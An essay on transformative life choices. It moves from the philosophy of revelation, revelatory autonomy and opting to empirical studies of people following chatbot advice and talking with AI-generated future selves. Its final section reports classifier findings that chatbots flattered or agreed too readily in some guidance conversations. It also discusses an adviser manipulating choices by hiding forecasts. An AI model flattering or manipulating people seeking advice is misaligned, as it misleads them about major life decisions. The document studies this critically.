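Her 2019 reply suggests a better answer, which is that people choose which future self they want to discover. Mara may be curious about life as a nurse but not about life as a prisoner, so r can be high for one and low for the other. She must have some reason for the difference, though, and it presumably comes from what she has heard about nurses and prisoners. Her choice would then depend on other people's reports, which the appeal to discovery had seemed to make unnecessary.

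Discovery also looks too weak a reason for some choices. McQueen imagines asking an expectant mother why she decided to become pregnant. "I wanted to discover what it would be like to be a parent" is not a good enough answer unless she also wanted to love and care for a child. A similar answer would be just as bad if her husband asked why she had married him. McQueen reports a related objection from the philosopher Shupe about parents deciding whether their deaf child should have a cochlear implant. The child's experience of the implant matters most, so the parents' interest in discovery is largely irrelevant.

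Shupe thinks most of Paul's other examples escape this objection because the chooser is the person most affected. McQueen doubts it, since parenthood and career changes affect other people too. McQueen's doubt seems right in Mara's case, because a dying man could reasonably object to a nurse who had come mainly to see what the job would do to her.

Many people also choose for quite different reasons. Julia might go to Syria because she is a doctor and people there need one, and McQueen thinks this would justify her decision whatever the work turned out to be like. Paul can agree, because she has always allowed that people may choose for reasons other than what a life would be like. McQueen therefore distinguishes a strong version of Paul's view, on which discovery is the only rational basis for a transformative choice, from a weak one. On the weak version, someone who wants to choose by what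 the new life would be like has to rely on the value of discovery, because she can't assign a value to the life itself.

McQueen says Paul holds the weak version, but worries that Paul makes lived experience sound so important that readers will come away with the strong one. The weak version fits some people well. In McQueen's example, a woman wants to become a soldier purely to know what close combat is like. She has no patriotic feeling or family tradition to guide her, so she has to decide based on her curiosity.

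### What a forecast gives away

An adviser's knowledge could mean that someone else makes the discovery before Mara, that she can't make it for herself, or that the adviser tells her about it in advance. People can easily confuse these possibilities when they say that an adviser has left nothing to discover.

If the adviser knew how Mara would turn out and kept quiet, Mara could still discover it for herself, though she wouldn't be the first to know. Few tourists mind that a guidebook's author reached a town before them. A traveller who hasn't opened the guidebook can still find out for herself what it is like to stand in the square at dusk. Similarly, parents who ask a sonographer not to tell them their baby's sex still find it out at the birth, although the sonographer has known for months.

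Mara might even be the first to discover what her life as a nurse is like. The adviser has predicted a rating, and other nurses know what the work is like for them, but nobody has yet lived Mara's life as a nurse. Paul imagines a duplicate of the person choosing, who has the child first and reports back. That duplicate would come closer to making the discovery first, but the original would still have to become a parent to find out for herself.

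The adviser's knowledge makes more difference to what the person choosing can discover if someone tells her the outcome. A reader who has heard how a detective story ends can enjoy every page, but she can no longer find out who did it. How much this matters depends on why she is reading. The prologue to *Romeo and Juliet* gives away the lovers' deaths, but people still go to the play to see how it happens and be moved by it.

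Mara is more like someone watching *Romeo and Juliet*. Once she hears that she would be glad, she knows how things end, but like Paul's blind man, she would still have the experience itself to discover.

Even whether Mara would be glad remains partly open. She estimated a 20 per cent chance of an 8, and the adviser estimates 80 per cent. If she fully accepts the adviser's figure, she now expects an 8 but has a one-in-five chance of being disappointed, so she is exactly as uncertain as she was before. The forecast would have to be close to certain to leave her with almost nothing to find out about her rating.

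A detailed forecast would leave less to discover. Suppose the adviser tells Mara that she will lose interest in money, start going to church and find her old friends dull. She still won't know what it is like to be that woman, but she will know a good deal about who she would become, which is what Paul suggested she might want to discover. So Paul's point that a forecast can't convey experience shows only that part of the revelation would remain.

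Ismael (2019), in *Experience, Transformation, and Imagination*, argues that people often discover what is worth pursuing only after they choose, and that "transformation according to plan" is shallow because it rules out this kind of learning. Her examples mostly involve chance. A girl of thirteen idly picks up a book while waiting for her mother in a grocery store, and it changes her world. Someone at the CIA goes to a yoga class to support a friend with Parkinson's disease, and three months later wants only to open a yoga studio.

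If an adviser had predicted what the book would do for the girl and handed it to her, she would still have had to read it to see what was good about it. But if the adviser had also told her that the book would change her life, she might have spent the first few chapters waiting for that to happen. Ismael's worry therefore applies to Mara if she treats the forecast as a plan and keeps checking whether she has reached an 8, but much less if she forgets the number and pays attention to her patients.

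Mara could test how much the discovery still matters to her by supposing that nursing was forecast at only 6, the same as accountancy. If she would still want to retrain, she is curious about the life itself. Otherwise, she was mostly attracted by the higher rating.

She can also count both the rating and the value of discovery, where d is what discovery is worth to her on top of the rating. With a forecast of 5.5 for nursing, she should retrain if d is more than 0.5. With a forecast of 1 for prison, d would have to be more than 5, and hardly anyone values discovery that much. By her present standards, she rates a nurse's life at 3, so d would have to be more than 3 even for the hospice.

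A forecast therefore helps with the most serious objection to choosing for revelation, because Mara can use it to avoid experiences that would be new and terrible. But it also makes revelation less important. Paul turned to the value of discovery because the chooser had no other way to value what the new life would be like. A chooser with a good forecast has another way, so discovery becomes one consideration among several.

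The forecast also affects how other people might judge Mara if nursing goes badly. Paul says that we should hold people responsible for a transformative choice without necessarily blaming them for the outcome, because they couldn't have foreseen who they would become. Mara couldn't say that nobody had warned her, since she would have heard that she had a 20 per cent chance of ending up at 4, but that doesn't make retraining foolish.

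### A right to find out for oneself

If people value discovering who they will become, others may have some duty not to get in the way. In *Transformative experience and the right to revelatory autonomy*, Akhlaghi (2022) asks when it is permissible to interfere to stop someone from making a transformative choice. In one of his cases, which is quite like Mara's, Siavash is thinking of giving up a well-paid job in the city to become a schoolteacher, and his best friend Shireen wonders whether to try to stop him.

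Akhlaghi denies that Shireen may step in on the grounds that teaching would change Siavash for the worse, that stopping him would be in his best interests, or that teaching would have a lower expected value for him. He rejects these grounds because she can't know such things before Siavash has made the choice. Even if she could, she would have to decide whether to go by the interests Siavash has now or those he would have as a teacher, and Akhlaghi thinks favouring either would be arbitrary. Akhlaghi doesn't rule out all interference, though. If Siavash wanted to go on a killing spree to find out who he would become, she should obviously try to stop him.

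Akhlaghi proposes instead that people have a right to "revelatory autonomy", the right to decide for themselves to discover, by making a transformative choice, how their lives will go and who they will become. Others have a matching duty not to interfere. The right belongs to the person who faces the choice now, so Shireen doesn't have to work out what a future Siavash would want. Akhlaghi bases the right on the value of shaping oneself. Although people can't control who they will become, they can choose whether to find out, and having that choice helps them see the resulting person as themselves.

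Interference is permissible if and only if other moral considerations outweigh the right, as the victims' lives do in the case of the killer. The more a choice is likely to affect someone's core preferences and identity, the stronger those considerations have to be. Akhlaghi thinks it takes much less to justify interfering with someone's choice to eat her first cheeseburger than with her choice to go to university.

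He claims that even rational persuasion can violate the right. Shireen would respect Siavash's ability to reason if she gave him good arguments against teaching. But if she gave them too early or too forcefully, she could keep him from thinking the choice through for himself. She could also wrong him by arguing as if she were better placed than he is to know what teaching would be like for him.

Duarte d'Almeida and MacDonald (2025), in *Is There a Right to Revelatory Autonomy?*, agree with Akhlaghi that interfering with transformative choices is justified much less often than we usually think, but they deny that this requires a new moral right. They argue that his account does no better than the ones he rejects at avoiding claims to knowledge that nobody has. This criticism seems fair, at least when the interference is meant to protect the chooser. We can't decide whether the harm to a friend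 outweighs her right without some idea of how much harm she would suffer.

They also argue that the right wouldn't cover many transformative choices and would cover many that probably aren't transformative. To illustrate the second problem, suppose Mara was choosing between two similar accountancy firms and a friend hid one of the offer letters. Neither job would transform her, but the friend would have wronged her in much the same way as if he had hidden a letter from a nursing school. Ordinary respect for her decisions explains why hiding either letter would be wrong.

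Silver (2026), in *Don't Tell Me to Change*, accepts Akhlaghi's right but points out that it concerns only people who try to prevent a transformation, not those who try to bring one about. Silver adds a right to affirm the life one has had and the person one has been by choosing not to transform. This right also rests on the value of shaping oneself, since a person's earlier choices helped make her who she is and she is entitled to stand by them.

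Silver's main example adapts the film *The Terminator*, in which a man from the future tells Sarah Connor that her son will lead humanity in a war against intelligent machines. In Silver's version, the man demands that she have the child. She may well be obliged to, given what is at stake, but Silver thinks the demand would still wrong her. The man is about as well informed as a forecaster could be, so if Silver is right, knowing how someone will turn out doesn't by itself entitle anyone to make her become that person.

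A less dramatic example is Samuel, a strong student of seventeen who could skip his last year of school and go straight to university. Silver thinks his parents would wrong him by forcing him to go early, even if he would end up happier. Like Samuel, Mara is content where she is, and her adviser predicts she would be happier elsewhere.

### Recommending, forecasting and keeping quiet

On Akhlaghi's definition, Mara's adviser doesn't interfere when it recommends nursing, because it isn't trying to stop a transformative choice. A friend who then gives her good arguments for staying an accountant does interfere. This is odd, since the adviser may be pressing her just as hard. The right Silver describes removes the asymmetry, because it protects someone who wants to stay the same.

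A single suggestion that Mara can easily ignore still doesn't seem to violate anything. Silver means "compel" in the same thin sense as Akhlaghi's "interfere", which includes rational persuasion, but Silver's examples involve demands and expectations. It would be different if the adviser told Mara every morning that she should take up nursing, or waited to suggest it until she had quarrelled with a client. Akhlaghi's complaint about arguments made too early or too forcefully would then apply, even if everything the adviser said was true.

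The University of Cambridge quotes Akhlaghi as saying that giving someone factual information can be justified when she asks for it. He also repeats that it is disrespectful to offer evidence as if one had privileged knowledge of what an experience would be like for her. If Mara asks about fees and how many students drop out, the adviser is clearly justified in telling her. The forecast "you would rate your life at 8" is harder to classify because it is both a factual prediction and a claim about how she in particular would respond.

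Whether this disrespects her depends on what is wrong with claiming privileged knowledge. In another of Akhlaghi's cases, Charlie has held his own baby and might tell his brother Adam what it would be like for Adam to hold one. Charlie would be claiming knowledge he doesn't have, because Adam might feel fear where Charlie felt joy. Mara's adviser could avoid that mistake by saying that it predicts an 8, explaining how often such predictions have been right and admitting that it can't tell her what the work would be like. If Akhlaghi's objection is to false claims of knowledge, it doesn't apply to an honest forecast.

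He might reply that even an honest forecast leaves Mara with less to discover. But a forecast of 0.8 takes away rather little. If she asked for it, she also chose how much to know in advance, which seems to be an exercise of her autonomy. The adviser has a weaker defence if she didn't ask, because she might have preferred to find out without a number in her head, and the adviser can't take the number back. Akhlaghi allows that whether someone asked for interference can affect how easy it is to justify.

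An adviser might also refuse to tell Mara its forecast so that she can find out for herself. If she has said she doesn't want to know, keeping quiet respects her wishes, as it does when the sonographer says nothing. If she has asked, the adviser is deciding for her how much she should know before she chooses. A right to discover something doesn't require other people to keep it from her. Akhlaghi lists coercion, manipulation, force and rational persuasion as ways to interfere, and a plain refusal, though unhelpful, is probably none of these. But hiding a forecast of 3 to get her to enrol, or an 8 to get her to stay, would be manipulation.

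Mara can infer from a recommendation alone that the forecast is good. If she wants to find out for herself how the choice turns out, she has to say so before the adviser recommends anything.

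## What should an experienced adviser do in a big decision?

If Mara does want advice, the adviser can recommend a choice and also tell her what kind of decision she faces, which steps she could reverse and what people tend to find out too late. It may have followed thousands of people through the same career change, which she will probably make once at most.

### Picking, choosing and opting

Ullmann-Margalit's *Opting* (1984–85, reworked in 2006 as *Big Decisions*) compares decision theory with Newtonian physics, which works for middle-sized objects but not for very small or very large ones. Decision theory similarly suits medium decisions, in which a person has settled preferences and can choose for reasons. *Transformative choice and “Big Decisions”*, from Oxford University Press, gives the example of planning the week's groceries.

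In a small decision, a person has no reason to prefer one option to another. A shopper facing a row of identical soup cans picks one rather than choosing it. A decision can be small in this sense even when the stakes are high. Ben-Menahem (2020), in *Changing one's mind*, recalls the example of two identical doors, one of which hides a treasure. It matters a great deal which door someone opens, but she can still only pick, because she has no reason to prefer either.

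In big decisions, according to Ullmann-Margalit, people opt. Opting has four marks:

- The decision is likely to transform the person's core beliefs and desires, fairly abruptly.
- She can't reverse it, or could do so only at a prohibitive cost.
- She knows both of these things when she decides, and believes she has at least two viable options.
- The option she rejects stays with her, and she may go on measuring her life against it.

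Mara's decision has most of these features, though an accountant who becomes a nurse can presumably go back to accounting. Ullmann-Margalit would reply that the person who went back would be a different person from the contented accountant who left.

Someone who converts changes her life just as deeply and knows it, but feels she has no choice. She usually comes to see her old life as wrong. Ullmann-Margalit suspects that the Apostles were converts, and so was Tolstoy when he went to live as a peasant. Not everyone who changes religion converts in Ullmann-Margalit's sense. Heinrich Heine and Gustav Mahler became Christians to remove an obstacle to their careers, so they may have been opting, or even making an ordinary decision.

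Someone who drifts knows she is making decisions but doesn't notice that any of them is big. Ullmann-Margalit quotes the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann, who observed that a series of small commitments can lock a person into a career or a marriage without any definite decision. They also cite a study that found many lawbreakers had begun their criminal careers this way.

An observer may be unable to tell these apart, because they differ in what the person believes. If Mara enrols on a nursing course, she is opting if she thinks she could reasonably have stayed. If she feels she has to go, she is converting. If she signs up for one evening module because it looks interesting, then another, she may be drifting.

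### Why opting might not be rational

People decide based on their beliefs and desires, which Ullmann-Margalit calls their rationality base. She argues that opting replaces this base with another.

Ordinary learning changes people's beliefs too, but in ways they can work out. If Mara hears that the local hospice is closing, she can work out how that affects her chances of a job nearby. Ullmann-Margalit thinks opting changes how someone sorts and interprets her experience, much as a person looking at an ambiguous drawing comes to see the other figure, and that she can't work out the new arrangement from the old one. Ben-Menahem quotes a line from the 2006 version that describes opting as "a gamble on one's future self".

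This doesn't make people who opt irrational. Ullmann-Margalit distinguishes three meanings of "rational": optimal, reasonable, and merely not mad. She denies that anyone can opt optimally, but leaves open whether people can opt reasonably.

In *Transformative Choices*, Chang argues that the cases Ullmann-Margalit and Paul describe raise no difficulty for standard accounts of rational choice, because the person changes through something that happens after the choice. She contrasts them with cases in which making the choice itself transforms the person.

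Ben-Menahem disputes a further argument from 2006, that people's most basic values are like the axioms of geometry, which nobody can prove from within the system. She replies that people's beliefs aren't structured so neatly. People become disillusioned with communism or kibbutz life after seeing where it has led, and only then question its foundations. That seems right, and it suggests one way an experienced adviser can help. Mara can't see where a life built around free evenings leads, but the adviser may know many people who have lived that way for thirty years.

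### What thousands of cases can add

In a note to *Big Decisions*, Ullmann-Margalit remarks that marrying is rare in any one person's life but common across a population, since most people do it at least once. She was thinking of institutions that might steer such decisions, but the same fact lets an adviser gain experience of them. Mara has never left accountancy for nursing before, but an adviser could learn from the records of many people who have tried.

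In the earlier essay, Ullmann-Margalit doubted that this would help, speculating that people facing such rare and demanding decisions can hardly draw on their own past experience or anyone else's. This seems too pessimistic about other people's experience. Mara can still learn from others about the fees, the night shifts and the usual reasons for quitting, even if her change of outlook is unique to her.

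The record is especially useful on timing. Suppose that 30 of every 100 accountants who start the course leave it, 20 of those 30 during their first winter on the wards, and that hardly anyone goes back to accountancy after the second year. The adviser could tell Mara that misery in the first winter is common, and that she should decide before the second year ends. This would also protect her from drifting, because the adviser has seen which step commits people and can tell her before she takes it, when she might otherwise recognize it only afterwards.

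But everyone in the record took only one path. The record can show how often nurses think about their old careers, but not whether they were right to miss them, because nobody observed the lives they gave up. It also describes other people, whose experience may not predict how the choice would affect the person deciding. Conducting ten thousand weddings teaches a registrar very little about how marriage to a particular man would affect a particular woman.

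There are also some decisions that few people ever face. Ullmann-Margalit's possible cases of opting include Edward VIII's decision to give up the British throne to marry the woman he loved. An adviser who had studied earlier abdications would not have had much to tell him.

### Trying part of it

Ullmann-Margalit's suggestion for opting reasonably is to avoid having to opt, by replacing one big decision with several smaller steps that can be reversed. Someone offered a professorship in a country she has never seen could first teach there for a term, then bring her family for a year. By the time she decides whether to accept, the decision may no longer seem big.

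In 1999 Ullmann-Margalit and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein included small steps among what they called second-order decisions, which are decisions about how to decide. *Second-Order Decisions* also lists delegation and the use of rules, which suits people who expect many similar decisions. Small steps suit someone who lacks reliable information and has reason to fear consequences she can't foresee, which describes most people facing a transformative choice. If Mara did what the adviser recommended, she would be delegating. Others may influence a delegate, so she might want to know whether any nursing colleges pay the adviser.

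The value of a trial to Mara depends on how much she trusts the forecast. Suppose she could volunteer in a hospice for three months, and that this encourages 75 per cent of people who would flourish as nurses and discourages 75 per cent of those who wouldn't. The table uses the earlier ratings (8 or 4 for nursing, 6 for accountancy) and her estimate of 0.2 from before she heard the forecast. It leaves out the cost of retraining and assumes she takes whichever option looks better at the time.

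| Trust in the adviser | Chance of an 8 before the trial | Expected rating without a trial | Expected rating with a trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.80 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| 75% | 0.65 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 6.0 | 6.5 |
| 25% | 0.35 | 6.0 | 6.2 |
| None | 0.20 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

If Mara fully trusts the adviser, she gains nothing from the trial. Even a discouraging three months would lower her chance of an 8 only from 0.80 to 0.57. Nursing would still have an expected rating of 6.3, so she would choose it anyway. If she half trusts the adviser, the trial is worth half a point, because its result would determine her choice. An adviser should therefore help a sceptic arrange a trial before trying to convince her.

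The calculation assumes that the trial gives Mara the right kind of evidence. She would judge those three months largely by an accountant's standards, and people who end up loving the work may hate it at first. If so, she would learn little from a bad trial. An adviser that has compared other people's early impressions with their later ratings could tell her how much weight to give her own early impressions.

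Some choices can't be fully tested on a small scale. UTS's *Making a big life-changing decision* (2026) advises people to test what they can, but warns that living together isn't the same as marriage, nor is a weekend with a niece the same as parenthood. Parenthood is especially hard to try because having a child is irreversible. Nursing is easier, since Mara could volunteer, take unpaid leave or study part-time. But none of these would show her what it is like to depend on nursing for her living, with no office job to go back to.

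Small steps can also lead people into a big commitment without their ever deciding to make it. The Institute for Family Studies' *Maybe I Do* describes research on couples who move in together before deciding whether to marry. Moving in sharply increases the constraints on leaving, such as a shared lease, but on average it doesn't make couples more dedicated to a future together. Some couples who would have separated if they had kept their own homes may therefore marry. Couples who settled their intentions before moving in seem to be at less risk.

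Mara could protect herself in the same way by deciding, before she takes leave, when she will review it and what would make her go back. The adviser could hold her to the review date. She might still drift a little, because each step may change how she judges the next one. After a year of part-time shifts, she may find the next commitment easy to accept partly because the shifts have changed what she wants.

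### More than satisfaction

Sunstein later argued in *Deciding to Opt* (2023) that because transformative choices change people's preferences, people should ask which option would make their lives better rather than which would satisfy their preferences. He thinks three things bear on the answer: pleasure, a sense of purpose, and what psychologists call psychological richness. A psychologically rich life contains varied experiences and perspectives, including some that challenge and change what a person values.

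Mara's adviser has been forecasting a single rating, which may hide these differences. Suppose it could forecast pleasure, purpose and richness separately, and gave nursing 5, 9 and 8 and accountancy 7, 5 and 4. If Mara weights purpose and richness equally, nursing scores higher as long as pleasure gets less than two-thirds of the total weight. She would learn more from these separate forecasts than from a single rating of 8, because she could see what she would gain and give up with each career.

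If richness is part of what makes a life good, then so is transformation, even though it also makes lives harder to compare. Unlike a bare appeal to discovery, this doesn't imply that a prison sentence is worth choosing, because the prisoner would probably lose far more in pleasure and purpose than she gained in variety.

Asking about welfare may not avoid the problem of changing selves. Mara the accountant may think a quiet life is good, while Mara the nurse may think it is sheltered. They would then weigh richness differently, and the adviser would again have to ask whose weighting to use.

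### How people make big decisions

Camilleri (2023), in *An investigation of big life decisions*, began by asking 62 people what makes a decision big. From their answers he drew up ten elements:

- The decision is rare, uncertain, costly and hard to reverse.
- It has long-lasting effects, touches several areas of life and affects several people.
- It rules out other options, takes a lot of thought and involves the person's morals or values.

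Several of these match Ullmann-Margalit's marks, but none is that the decision changes who the person is. Perhaps people don't expect to change, as the study of what they would pay for concert tickets suggested, or perhaps they took the change for granted. Either way, an adviser shouldn't assume that someone who calls a decision big has noticed that it could change who they are, which is the part that worries philosophers.

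In a second study, 120 people rated 58 types of decision for importance and estimated how many adults would count each among their ten biggest. Marrying, having a child and buying a home stood out as both important and common. Buying a home may be expensive and hard to undo, but it rarely gives anyone new values, so an adviser could treat it as a medium decision.

For his main study, Camilleri asked 658 Americans aged 20 to 79 to describe their ten biggest past decisions and judge how good each had been. An adviser might want to learn from such records, but they leave out the lives that people drifted into, because he studied only decisions in which people knowingly chose between options. Favourable memories are also weaker evidence of good decisions than they seem. Camilleri cites evidence that people like an option more once they have chosen it, particularly after a difficult choice, and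 that unpleasant feelings about the past tend to fade.

In *The transformative potential of decisions*, Hechtlinger, Leuker and Hertwig treat transformation as a matter of degree. Decisions differ, among other things, in how long their effects seem likely to last and in how well a person can know whether they will leave her better or worse off. Mara's forecast, if she trusts it, makes her less uncertain about whether she would be better off, but it does not shorten the effects.

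The Max Planck Society's *How people make life's biggest decisions* also summarises simple strategies that Shahar Hechtlinger and colleagues have proposed for different difficulties. When reasons conflict, a person can count the reasons for and against each option without weighing them. When she expects to change, she can pick the option that fits the person she would ideally like to be. When she doesn't know what the experience will be like, she can learn from people who have had it. When the decision is hard to reverse, she can try the option in a small way before committing.

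These proposals about what would be sensible don't always agree. The man who dreaded becoming a boring father would have stayed childless if he had followed his ideal self, but might have had the child if he had listened to his friends. A good adviser could at least tell Mara which difficulty is holding her up, since a list of pros and cons won't help someone whose real fear is not being able to go back.

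### When a coin gives the advice

*Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2020) reports a large experiment in which chance took the place of an adviser. According to NBER's *To Change, or Not to Change* (2016), the economist Steven Levitt used his website to invite undecided people to toss a virtual coin. Their questions ranged from whether to divorce to whether to change their hair colour. Some got a result in favour of making the change, and others got one in favour of leaving things as they were.

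People assigned by the coin toss to make a change were much more likely to make one, and they were happier six months later than those assigned to stay put. Levitt concludes that people may be too cautious about life-changing decisions.

The coin makes this stronger evidence than an ordinary survey. People who leave their jobs may be happier afterwards because confident people are both happier and more likely to leave, but confident people are no more likely to get heads. Researchers can also estimate how changing affected the people swayed by the coin. Suppose 50 per cent of people changed after heads and 30 per cent after tails, and the heads group was 0.2 points happier on average. If the coin affected happiness only by getting people to change, then the 20 per cent it swayed gained an average of 0.2 / 0.20 = 1 point.

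That condition might not hold. Someone who gets heads may feel she has permission to leave, and blame herself less if it goes badly. Someone who gets tails and leaves anyway may feel she has ignored a warning. The coin would then affect people's happiness directly, much as a forecast can.

The result also comes from volunteers who were undecided enough to consult a coin. They probably already had decent reasons to change and needed a push, so we can infer little from their experience about Mara, who hadn't been wondering whether to leave. Six months is early in a transformation, and we can't tell from a happiness score which standards people used to judge their lives.

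Still, the study gives developers a comparison. The coin toss used no information about the people involved, yet those whose coin landed on change did better than those whose coin landed on staying. If an adviser mostly recommends change, and undecided people who follow its advice end up happier, its forecasts may have contributed nothing. Before crediting the adviser with insight, someone should check whether its clients do better than people who tossed a coin.

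Tossing a coin can also help someone see what they want, even if they ignore the result. In a note, Ullmann-Margalit quotes a poem by Piet Hein, which says that when you can't make up your mind and toss a penny, you suddenly know what you are hoping for while it is in the air. She also describes how Phoebe Ellsworth used one of Janis's balance sheets to weigh a job at another university. Halfway through, Ellsworth found that it wasn't coming out right and she would have to get some pluses over to the other side. A recommendation could also show Mara what she wants. If she is disappointed when the adviser says "nursing", she has learned something about her present wishes, though not about what she would want in five years.

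### Choosing from a ranked list

Ji worries that advice can leave a person drifting while she seems to be choosing. For example, a system might rank some paths, describe one as the best fit and offer a plan, which she accepts. This looks like a meaningful decision from the outside, even though the system may already have determined which futures seemed realistic or responsible, and she may never have asked what kind of life the plan would lead to. Ji calls this the illusion of opting, and thinks it can arise even when people have many options.

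In one of Ji's examples, a student takes up computer science because AI seems to make the training valuable, but AI then automates much of the simpler work that beginners used to do. Nobody lied to the student, but AI helped make the career look attractive while changing what that career would be.

Ji borrows the terms "converting" and "drifting" from Ullmann-Margalit but changes the meaning of the first, describing converting as coercion that overtakes a person's agency. In Ullmann-Margalit's account, the convert feels compelled even if nobody is compelling her. Nobody forced Tolstoy to live as a peasant, for example. Ji's drifter is closer to the original, although Ji emphasizes inertia and institutional pressure more, while Ullmann-Margalit puts more emphasis on the person's failure to notice that a step is big.

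The original version of converting may serve Ji's argument better. Ullmann-Margalit speculates that people find opting so hard to face that they sometimes arrange for one option to seem inevitable. An adviser could make this easy. If it tells Mara that nursing is a 97 per cent match, she can stop weighing reasons and feel called to nursing. The adviser would not have coerced her, and she might be grateful to be spared the decision.

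Ji explains conceptually how a ranked list could turn opting into drifting, but doesn't measure how often this happens or compare people with and without such lists. Advice from parents and careers offices can have the same effect, and an adviser that knows which steps commit people is unusually well placed to prevent it.

Ji wants systems to practise "existential honesty", which means admitting what prediction can't settle. A system that forecasts 8 give or take 1 still presents the value of the life as something it has measured, so stating a margin of error isn't enough. The system should also reveal which values its ranking assumes and which options it has made harder to see. For example, Mara's adviser may put nursing first if it ranks careers by predicted satisfaction but tenth if it ranks them by free time, in which case she would probably never think about nursing.

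Ji also points out that the same recommendation influences some people more than others. Someone with savings and well-informed friends can treat it as one opinion among several, but for someone without them it may be the only guidance she has. Small steps are also harder for some people to take. Three months of unpaid volunteering is a reasonable precaution for an accountant but impossible for many others. Ji's remedies include lasting records of the assumptions behind a recommendation and help for people who need to return to a path they gave up.

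Before Mara enrols, the adviser could tell her most of this in a few sentences. It could say that it ranked careers by predicted satisfaction, that it gives her an 80 per cent chance of an 8, and that it can't tell her whether she ought to want the life that would get that score. It could add that she can still get her old job back until the end of the second year, and offer to remind her a month before then.

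## What happens when people take life advice from AI systems?

Mara and her adviser are imaginary, but people already ask chatbots whether to take a job or move across the world. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examines a random sample of 1 million conversations with Claude, the company's chatbot. In roughly 6 per cent of them, people wanted guidance on what to do next in their lives.

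A chatbot that mainly flattered people would be a poor guide. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic reports that an automatic classifier found flattery or too-ready agreement in 9 per cent of the guidance conversations, including 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality.

To find out whether people act on such advice, and whether it does them any good, researchers have to contact them again later.

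### Three weeks after the conversation

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. A representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK each talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. About 95 per cent of participants answered further questions two to three weeks later.

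Of the people who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6 per cent said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5 per cent of those who had chatted about hobbies. The chatbot gave advice in the hobby conversations too, and some people may have said yes because they thought the researchers hoped to hear it. The difference of 16 percentage points is therefore a better measure of the effect of discussing a personal problem than the 75.6 per cent alone. The difference still relies on people's own reports, since nobody checked what they had done.

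The researchers also used software to rate how consequential, time-consuming and hard to reverse each piece of advice was. People followed high-stakes advice about as often as trivial advice, which Luettgau and colleagues find worrying. But these were actions taken within three weeks, which is hardly enough time to complete a career change. Someone told to retrain as a nurse, for example, might have requested a prospectus by then.

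The trial also tested the effect of giving the chatbot personal information, such as the person's age and answers to a questionnaire. This raised the share who followed the advice from 73.6 to 77.7 per cent. Luettgau and colleagues think the effect could be larger for commercial chatbots that remember hundreds of conversations with the same person.

The advice did not make people feel any better than a chat about hobbies did. The researchers combined ten questionnaires into a well-being score. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower than the hobby group, and at the follow-up there was no difference. People who followed the advice improved more than those who ignored it, but this was equally true of advice about hobbies. Perhaps people who were ready to change something were more likely both to follow advice and to feel better anyway.

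So a high rate of following advice is not evidence that the advice was good. The trial is weaker evidence about whether career advice helps people in the long run. Retraining would make most people poorer and more tired at first, so even excellent advice to retrain could look bad after three weeks. The chatbot also did not claim to know how anyone's life would turn out.

### Meeting an older self

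Poonsiriwong and colleagues built AI-generated future selves that are closer to Mara's adviser, because each one described a whole life that followed from a particular choice. The 192 participants, all Americans aged 18 to 28, each named a decision they expected to face in the next year and two options they were unsure about. Most decisions concerned education, work or moving, and only six concerned relationships or family.

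Participants answered questions about their lives and hopes, then uploaded a photograph and a voice recording. A language model wrote memories for a version of the participant who was 30 years older and had taken one of the options. An aged, animated portrait of the participant then talked about that life in a clone of their voice. The conversations lasted about seven to ten minutes.

The researchers randomly divided the participants into five groups of about 38. The control group thought the decision over in their usual way, without AI. The other four groups met a future self who had chosen option A, one who had chosen option B, both, or both plus a third who had taken a path the system suggested. Everyone stated a preference before and after.

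| Future selves the participant met | Change in preference | With AI | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A only | Switched to A | 18.4% | 8.1% |
| Option B only | Switched to B | 15.4% | 5.3% |
| Options A and B | Switched to either | 34.2% | 10.8% |
| Options A, B and a new option C | Chose a new option | 20.0% | 2.7% |

The effect of meeting a single future self narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for significance, with p-values of 0.068 for option A and 0.054 for option B, although the paper's abstract calls it significant. The percentages for option A amount to 7 people out of 38 against 3 out of 37. The paper also gives two different control figures for switches to option B, 5.3 and 2.7 per cent. The results for the two larger groups of future selves were significant at the 0.05 level.

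The new option is the most relevant to Mara, who hadn't been considering nursing either. A participant torn between medicine and engineering, for example, might meet herself as a professor of bioengineering. Eight of the 40 people who met a third self chose its path. But the control group heard no new suggestion, so we can't tell how much the avatar contributed. Some of the eight might have liked the idea just as much if they had read it on a card.

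The researchers designed the system to show how each choice could turn out well. They describe the future selves as "simulations, not prophecies", and none was a validated forecast. Participants who met two future selves therefore heard two accounts of a broadly contented life. Some of these participants switched to A and others to B, as one would expect if each avatar made a good case for its own path. Nobody has evidence about which path would have suited them better.

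The study also recorded only what people said they preferred straight after the conversation. Those who switched tended to report weaker intentions to follow through.

A companion study suggests that the animated portrait may not matter much. In *Future You*, Albrecht, Yin and colleagues (2025) had 92 people talk for seven minutes with either a neutral voice chatbot or a simulated future self, which took the form of text, voice or an avatar. All three versions of the future self increased people's hope, motivation and sense of connection with the person they would become, compared with the neutral chatbot, and there were no significant differences between the three. The format did seem to affect what people talked about, with more discussion of careers in text and more personal reflection with the voice and avatar versions.

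But in the larger study, the sense of connection also rose among people who had only thought about their decision, and the avatars did not raise it significantly more. Both results would make sense if thinking about one's own future is what strengthens the connection, since people talking to a neutral chatbot presumably had little reason to do that. If so, Mara might get the same benefit from spending an evening writing about her future.

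### A good forecast or a good pitch?

If Mara enrols after talking to her adviser, she may have done so because its forecasts have a good record or because it is good at making nursing sound attractive. People changed their minds after talking to the future selves even though those had no forecasting record.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues examined what predicted a change of mind. People were somewhat more likely to switch if they found the avatar persuasive or had started with a stronger sense of control over their lives. Neither result was statistically significant by the usual standard, although the abstract says that both factors predicted change. Trust in the avatar didn't predict switching, and the estimated relationship was slightly negative.

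This is weak evidence that persuasion mattered more than trust, because the analysis included more than 30 variables for only 192 people. Participants also rated the avatar's persuasiveness after the conversation, so changing their minds may well have led them to rate it as more persuasive.

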